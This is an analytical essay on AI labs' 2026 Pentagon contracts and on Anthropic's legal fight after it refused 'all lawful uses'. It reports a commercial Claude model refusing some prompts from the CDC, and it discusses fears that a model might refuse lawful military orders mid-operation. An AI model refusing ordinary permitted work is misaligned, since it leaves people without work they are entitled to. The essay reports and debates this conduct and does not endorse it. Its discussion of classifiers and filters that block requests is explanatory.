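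OpenAI's contract is weaker on weapons than its public summary suggests. The summary's red line is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", with no exceptions, but the contract forbids this only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. No law prohibits autonomous weapons, as Warren pointed out to Hegseth, and the main Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon could argue that a commander who decides when to launch an autonomous weapon has exercised that judgment, even if nobody approves each target.

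OpenAI says that running its model only in the cloud keeps it out of fully autonomous weapons. Such weapons, it argues, would need a model on the device itself, which the company calls edge deployment, and the contract doesn't provide for that. The restriction is a real obstacle for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less so for a weapon that stays connected, since a model in a data center could pick a target and send the coordinates. Google's clause is weaker, but it does mention target selection explicitly.

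OpenAI also says it doesn't matter if the government later relaxes its rules, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". The published wording cites Directive 3000.09, dated January 25, 2023, in a requirement for testing, but the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. In June, Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year. Unless another part of the contract fixes the older version in place, the Pentagon could change what the clause on human control requires.

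### One request under both contracts

Suppose a military office buys a year of phone location records from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information. The records don't include names. An analyst asks the model to find phones that spend most nights near a naval shipyard and have also been to a certain foreign consulate, then to match each phone to a home address and a likely owner. The office has no warrant and suspects nobody in particular. It wants to find spies, but nearly everyone in the data is an American with no connection to spying.

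It is probably legal for the government to buy commercially available data and analyze it with AI. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone location history from a phone company, but government agencies have argued that the ruling doesn't apply to data anyone can buy. In Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, says the law doesn't stop the government from buying such data or restrict the use of AI to analyze it, even if the result amounts to mass surveillance.

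The Pentagon could very likely go ahead with the search under the wording that OpenAI published on February 28. That wording required it to follow the Fourth Amendment and surveillance law and to have a defined foreign intelligence purpose, and the office would say it had done both. The wording also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but the office could call a search limited to one shipyard and one consulate constrained, and might deny that information anyone can buy is private.

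On March 2, after a public backlash, OpenAI announced additional wording that prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This covers the analyst's request much more directly, but the Pentagon would still have two arguments. The new text begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so the office could say it prohibits only what the law already prohibits. This is a poor reading, because buying the data is lawful and the mention of it would then be pointless. The office would have a better argument if it said that it was deliberately looking for foreign agents and that the Americans' records were incidental. That would be hard to maintain after the model had matched the phones to Americans' homes, and harder still if someone used the list to follow a particular person.

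OpenAI would have several chances to refuse. The first came in the negotiations, when it got the March clause, although Axios reported the next day that the two sides had not formally signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). The company could also refuse to serve the National Security Agency and similar agencies, since the Pentagon agreed that they would need a separate contract. If an office covered by the agreement made the request, the model could decline it or a classifier could block it. But the classifier might receive only a table of device numbers and coordinates, with no sign that the phones belonged to Americans or that the data came from a broker. A cleared engineer might know whose data it was and where it came from if the office had asked for help. Once OpenAI found out, it could object that the Pentagon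 had broken the contract and, by its own account, end it.

Google's position is simpler because the request has a lawful purpose, so the contract permits it. The sentence about mass surveillance expresses only a preference, and an analyst's review of the list could count as appropriate human oversight. Gemini might refuse at first, but the government could then ask Google to adjust the filter, and Google would have to help. The company would have no veto, so its best opportunity to refuse was in April, before it signed.

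Under either contract, the office's lawyers could also advise against the search, its commander could forbid it, or the analyst could decline to run it. If one company refused, the military could take the same data to another of the eight on its classified networks. A refusal would therefore stop the search only if the other companies' contracts were equally strict, which is why Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight had the same terms.

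### Should suppliers set limits at all?

The government's argument is about accountability. Trump's June memo says trust in the military rests on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that starts with the democratic process. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can remove the head of an AI lab. If a company's filter blocks a request during an operation, the commander, not the company, has to answer for the result. Another worry is that a supplier could withdraw its model during a war.

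Some of the labs' critics partly agree. Khlaaf called it worrying that companies now make decisions about warfare that are "ultimately state obligations", whether by recommending targets or by setting limits on a military's use of AI. Companies are also unreliable at keeping such limits. Google dropped its weapons pledge after less than seven years, when its executives changed their minds.

The six senators who wrote to the labs in March agreed that Congress is ultimately responsible for setting binding limits. But they argued that Congress had not yet done so, and that it was reasonable for companies to insist on safeguards in the meantime. Many uses are lawful even though legislators never chose to permit them. Congress wrote the main surveillance statutes before anyone could buy location data from millions of phones or have a machine analyze it all.

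Critics also object that much of what the Pentagon calls elected government is the executive branch setting rules for itself. Hegseth, who is not elected, ordered the "any lawful use" clause in an internal memo, and he can rewrite the policy on autonomous weapons without a vote. The June memo does tell agencies to respect Americans' privacy and civil liberties, but the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses this as lip service. Congress also can't judge limits in contracts it has not read.

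The government has the stronger argument about who should have the last word. A company's red line is a weak substitute for a law, because it covers one supplier and lasts only as long as the company wants it to. That is a reason for Congress to legislate, but not a reason to make companies agree to every lawful use in the meantime. Customers, including governments, routinely accept conditions in software licenses, and a buyer that dislikes them can go elsewhere. A law on bought data would settle the shipyard case for all eight suppliers, and it would bind the Pentagon even if the Pentagon built its own model.

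## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic was an established military supplier when it fell out with the Pentagon. American defense and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. The Pentagon had vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 Anthropic won one of the four AI agreements worth up to $200 million each. Neither side disputes this history, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

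### The two banned uses

Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but it always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court, gave an example of autonomous warfare in which Claude could identify a military target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met, and launch the weapon.

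Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans and could only rely on the Pentagon's promise. Once the Pentagon had installed a version of Claude Gov, the company could not see the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off. The government did not dispute this in court, so the unnamed source who told Fox News that Anthropic could see classified use was probably wrong.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

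Amodei gave different reasons for the two bans. He objected to surveillance because the law had gaps, as AI made it possible to watch Americans in ways that legislators had never considered. That objection would apply even to a perfect model. He objected to use in weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could be so grave, a concern that should lessen as models improve. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

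Michael gave a very different account of one part of the talks in a court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders had indicated at a December 4 meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a ban. Few commanders would accept that during a battle. But Anthropic was apparently offering exceptions to its bans, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy.

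### From the ultimatum to the ban

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied both that Claude endangered the military and that the military needed it.

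Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" provide the access Hegseth wanted.

In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. That evening OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement. The agency that runs shared purchasing for the government suspended all of Anthropic's models, and the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and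 other agencies cut the company off within days.

Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3. Anthropic received letters announcing them on March 4 but did not see the determinations until after it sued. On the morning the letters arrived, Michael, whose memo was the basis for the designation, wrote to Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here," but the talks failed. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days and applied the ban to contractors' Pentagon work.

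### Why two courts ruled

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic (2026) said in its petition to the D.C. Circuit that it had received a notice under each at the same time. On March 9 the company challenged one in San Francisco and the other in Washington, because Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit review exclusions under the newer law.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on Pentagon purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
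| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it covers | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Where a company can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
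| Ruling in 2026 | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful (September 25) |

Under both laws the secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available.

On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the first designation, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Since then the Pentagon has been able to exclude Anthropic under the 2018 act, while Lin's order has protected the company's other government business.

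### The San Francisco ruling

Lin decided on August 27 that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

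Much of the evidence of the officials' motives came from their own words. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael argued in a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the negotiations became public.

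The government's conduct also made its fears hard to believe. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security three days before calling Anthropic a threat. After the designation, federal officials whom Anthropic had briefed on its new Mythos model discussed working with the company. By April, the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use the model, according to news reports that Lin cited.

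Michael's memo also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's witnesses explained that a deployed model cannot change by itself, that an update means training a new model, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government's lawyers offered no evidence against this but argued that a future version might contain changes that tests would miss. They conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model.

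Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the older law's definition of a supply chain risk and that Hegseth should have given it notice and a chance to answer first. She found no legal basis for the ban on all business with military contractors, from which the Justice Department had already retreated. The department's lawyers had told the court, among other things, that contractors could use Claude on work for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Lin threw out the designation and made the injunction permanent, Gellis and Masnick reported in *supply chain risk* on the technology blog Techdirt. But she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

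### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Their central point was that Anthropic builds limits into Claude. The company trains the model on a set of principles and has blocked it from tasks such as making biological weapons. Government users had run into Claude's restrictions more than once.

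In one of those cases, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin saw no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. The judges in Washington took the refusals more seriously, as evidence that a supplier's training choices could stop a government employee from doing a job.

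They were also concerned that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, apparently the Maduro raid. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the software would keep working. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. The majority thought the episode still left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it.

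Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main steps in the court's reasoning. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Training a model to refuse certain requests can count as this, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it had no remote kill switch. The judges replied that the Pentagon could not use AI that was "trapped in amber" and would need new versions, all of them shaped by Anthropic.

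The majority accepted that Hegseth had no milder option and that a complete break was reasonable, because examining each contractor's every use of Claude would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. The judges also excused the lack of advance notice. Anthropic received the government's reasons on March 19 and argued against them, but Hegseth rejected its arguments on June 3, so the judges concluded that an earlier hearing would not have changed the result.

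Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the law, "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding functions, and Henderson thought it should apply only to acts that are similarly deceptive and subversive. On this reading, the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Under a broader reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

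Henderson has the better reading of what a person must do to fall under the 2018 law. The word "manipulate" alone could cover limits stated openly in a contract, but in a list of hostile acts it is weak evidence that Congress meant to include them. The majority can point out that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "an adversary" in the older law, which suggests that it wanted the law to cover more people. But that change concerns who might cause the harm, not what they must do.

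### Did the Pentagon punish speech or a refusal?

Katsas and Rao agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but they saw no link between the speech and the designation. They reasoned, in an opinion reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), that Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding and the Pentagon had hired it anyway. Talks continued after Amodei published a long essay in January asking for safeguards on AI weapons, and Hegseth acted only after the company refused the contract term. Henderson did not decide the question, because she thought the law did not authorize the designation.

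Both courts relied heavily on timing, but Amodei's February 26 statement refused the contract and also publicly criticized the government. An action taken the next day could have been a response to either.

The February 24 meeting is more useful evidence of Hegseth's motive. He told Anthropic, before Amodei publicly refused, that it could avoid the designation by signing. That suggests the contract mattered more to him than Anthropic's speech did. OpenAI's treatment fits this too, since it publicly claimed the same red lines and got an agreement. Lin's strongest evidence to the contrary is Michael's memo, which gave Anthropic's dealings with the press as a reason for the designation. Hegseth may well have had both motives, in which case the First Amendment question depends on whether he would have made the designation without his objection to Anthropic's speech.

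The same offer weakens the government's claim about risk. If officials believed that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, its signature would not have made them much safer. The threat looks more like a way to win a negotiation than a judgment about sabotage, although officials could reply that a supplier willing to accept every lawful use has less reason to interfere. The best evidence of their motive would be messages among Hegseth's staff from the week of the meeting.

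### The strongest case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is about its dependence on Anthropic. In February 2026 Claude was the only large language model it could use on classified networks, and Anthropic disagreed with it about what the model should do. David Parnas argued in 1985 that a successful test of a program is little evidence of how it will behave in similar cases. That applies at least as strongly to a language model, so the Pentagon's own tests could not rule out that a new version would refuse a lawful order. A commander whose model refuses an order in combat can't wait for Anthropic to retrain it. And if the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic only as a direct supplier, Claude would have remained in other contractors' software.

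The argument applies to every AI lab, which weakens it. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse some requests and says it kept full discretion over its safety filters. Anthropic differed in openly insisting on two limits, and a supplier that states its limits in advance is easier to plan around than one that doesn't.

Anthropic's best argument is that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying its product. The company had stated its limits in writing, the military had worked under them while praising the product, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch to another supplier. Instead, Hegseth used a power that Congress created to stop saboteurs, which also threatened the company's business with other customers. Under the majority's reading, a secretary could call any built-in restriction a manipulation, perhaps even Claude's refusal to help make biological weapons. The secretary would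 still have to find the exclusion necessary, but this panel seemed reluctant to question such a finding.

The Pentagon's case justifies dropping Claude and probably keeping it out of contractors' military software, but not cutting Anthropic off from every company that sells to the military or from agencies with no role in defense. The D.C. Circuit upheld only the exclusion from contractors' military software.

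### The petition for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel, or all of the D.C. Circuit's active judges, to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Hegseth had justified skipping advance notice with one sentence about an urgent national security interest. Anthropic argued that this gave it less protection than the court's precedents give alleged foreign terrorist organizations. It also cited Hegseth's public insults as evidence of a motive to retaliate.

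Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to different threats. Full courts rarely rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the D.C. Circuit to do so because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on November 20. The designation under the 2018 act remains in force in the meantime.

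Even a win there might not end the dispute. The government has appealed Lin's temporary order to a different appeals court, which put the case on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Either side could eventually ask the Supreme Court to step in.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business, including the July 2025 agreement, but it was much more worried about losing other customers. It told Lin that if all the bans stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than 100 business customers asked it what the designation meant for them. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defense.

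Anthropic forecast the billions while seeking a court order, and it assumed that the bans would take full effect. Lin blocked most of them after four weeks. The government cited news stories from April and June about Anthropic's growing revenue, but Lin discounted them because her order was already protecting the company. The D.C. Circuit never suspended the other designation, though, so Anthropic grew while the Pentagon was excluding it. This suggests that Anthropic can afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, but it does not show that the company could have afforded the boycott Hegseth announced.

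Some customers may still be dropping Anthropic as a precaution. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor may legally use Claude for a civilian client but still decide that keeping that work separate from its defense work isn't worth the trouble.

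Rivals mainly gained access to classified networks, through agreements the Pentagon announced about nine weeks after Anthropic refused. Some would probably have gained access anyway, since the Pentagon wanted more than one supplier. Even Reflection, which had no public model yet, was included, but no public evidence shows that this was because of Anthropic's absence.

Smaller defense firms that had built products around Claude had a harder time. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin about "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", and said that some members had to rebuild what they sold to the Pentagon. That passage gives no figure for the damage. A large contractor can move a few engineers to the job, whereas a start-up with one product might have to stop selling until it has replaced the model. The CCIA, an association of technology companies,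 also warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the court's broad definition leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

### What a company can do that its staff can't

Anthropic's refusal took effect as soon as its chief executive announced it, while Google's employees needed three months and thousands of signatures to get a promise that the company would let its Project Maven contract lapse. A company also owns its product, can negotiate the terms of its use, and can sue over a lost contract. An employee who objects to how a customer uses the product usually has no legal claim. The AI workers who supported Anthropic in court could only file a brief.

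But a company that refuses risks more than protesting employees, who can be fired. The government could shut Anthropic out of a market and frighten its other customers. A company's refusal also depends on a few executives, who can change their minds, as Google's did about its weapons pledge. And Anthropic was refusing much less than the Maven protesters, who wanted Google out of warfare technology altogether. Anthropic was willing to support nearly all of the Pentagon's work and was still negotiating a week after its public refusal.

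Anthropic's refusal did not visibly slow the military's use of AI. The number of people using Maven Smart System roughly doubled between January and September. The government's position hardened, and Trump's June memorandum directed agencies to keep suppliers from restricting AI that troops rely on. Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether the refusal prevented either of the banned uses, because the eight remaining suppliers' models run on networks that the public can't see.

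The dispute did make public the terms of the labs' contracts, which few people knew before February. The attention helped produce the clause on commercially bought data that OpenAI added in March, probably the most concrete limit from the episode. OpenAI could get that wording because the Pentagon needed to replace Claude quickly. A company that asks for similar limits now will be negotiating with a customer that has seven other suppliers. The company will also know that a court has upheld the designation.
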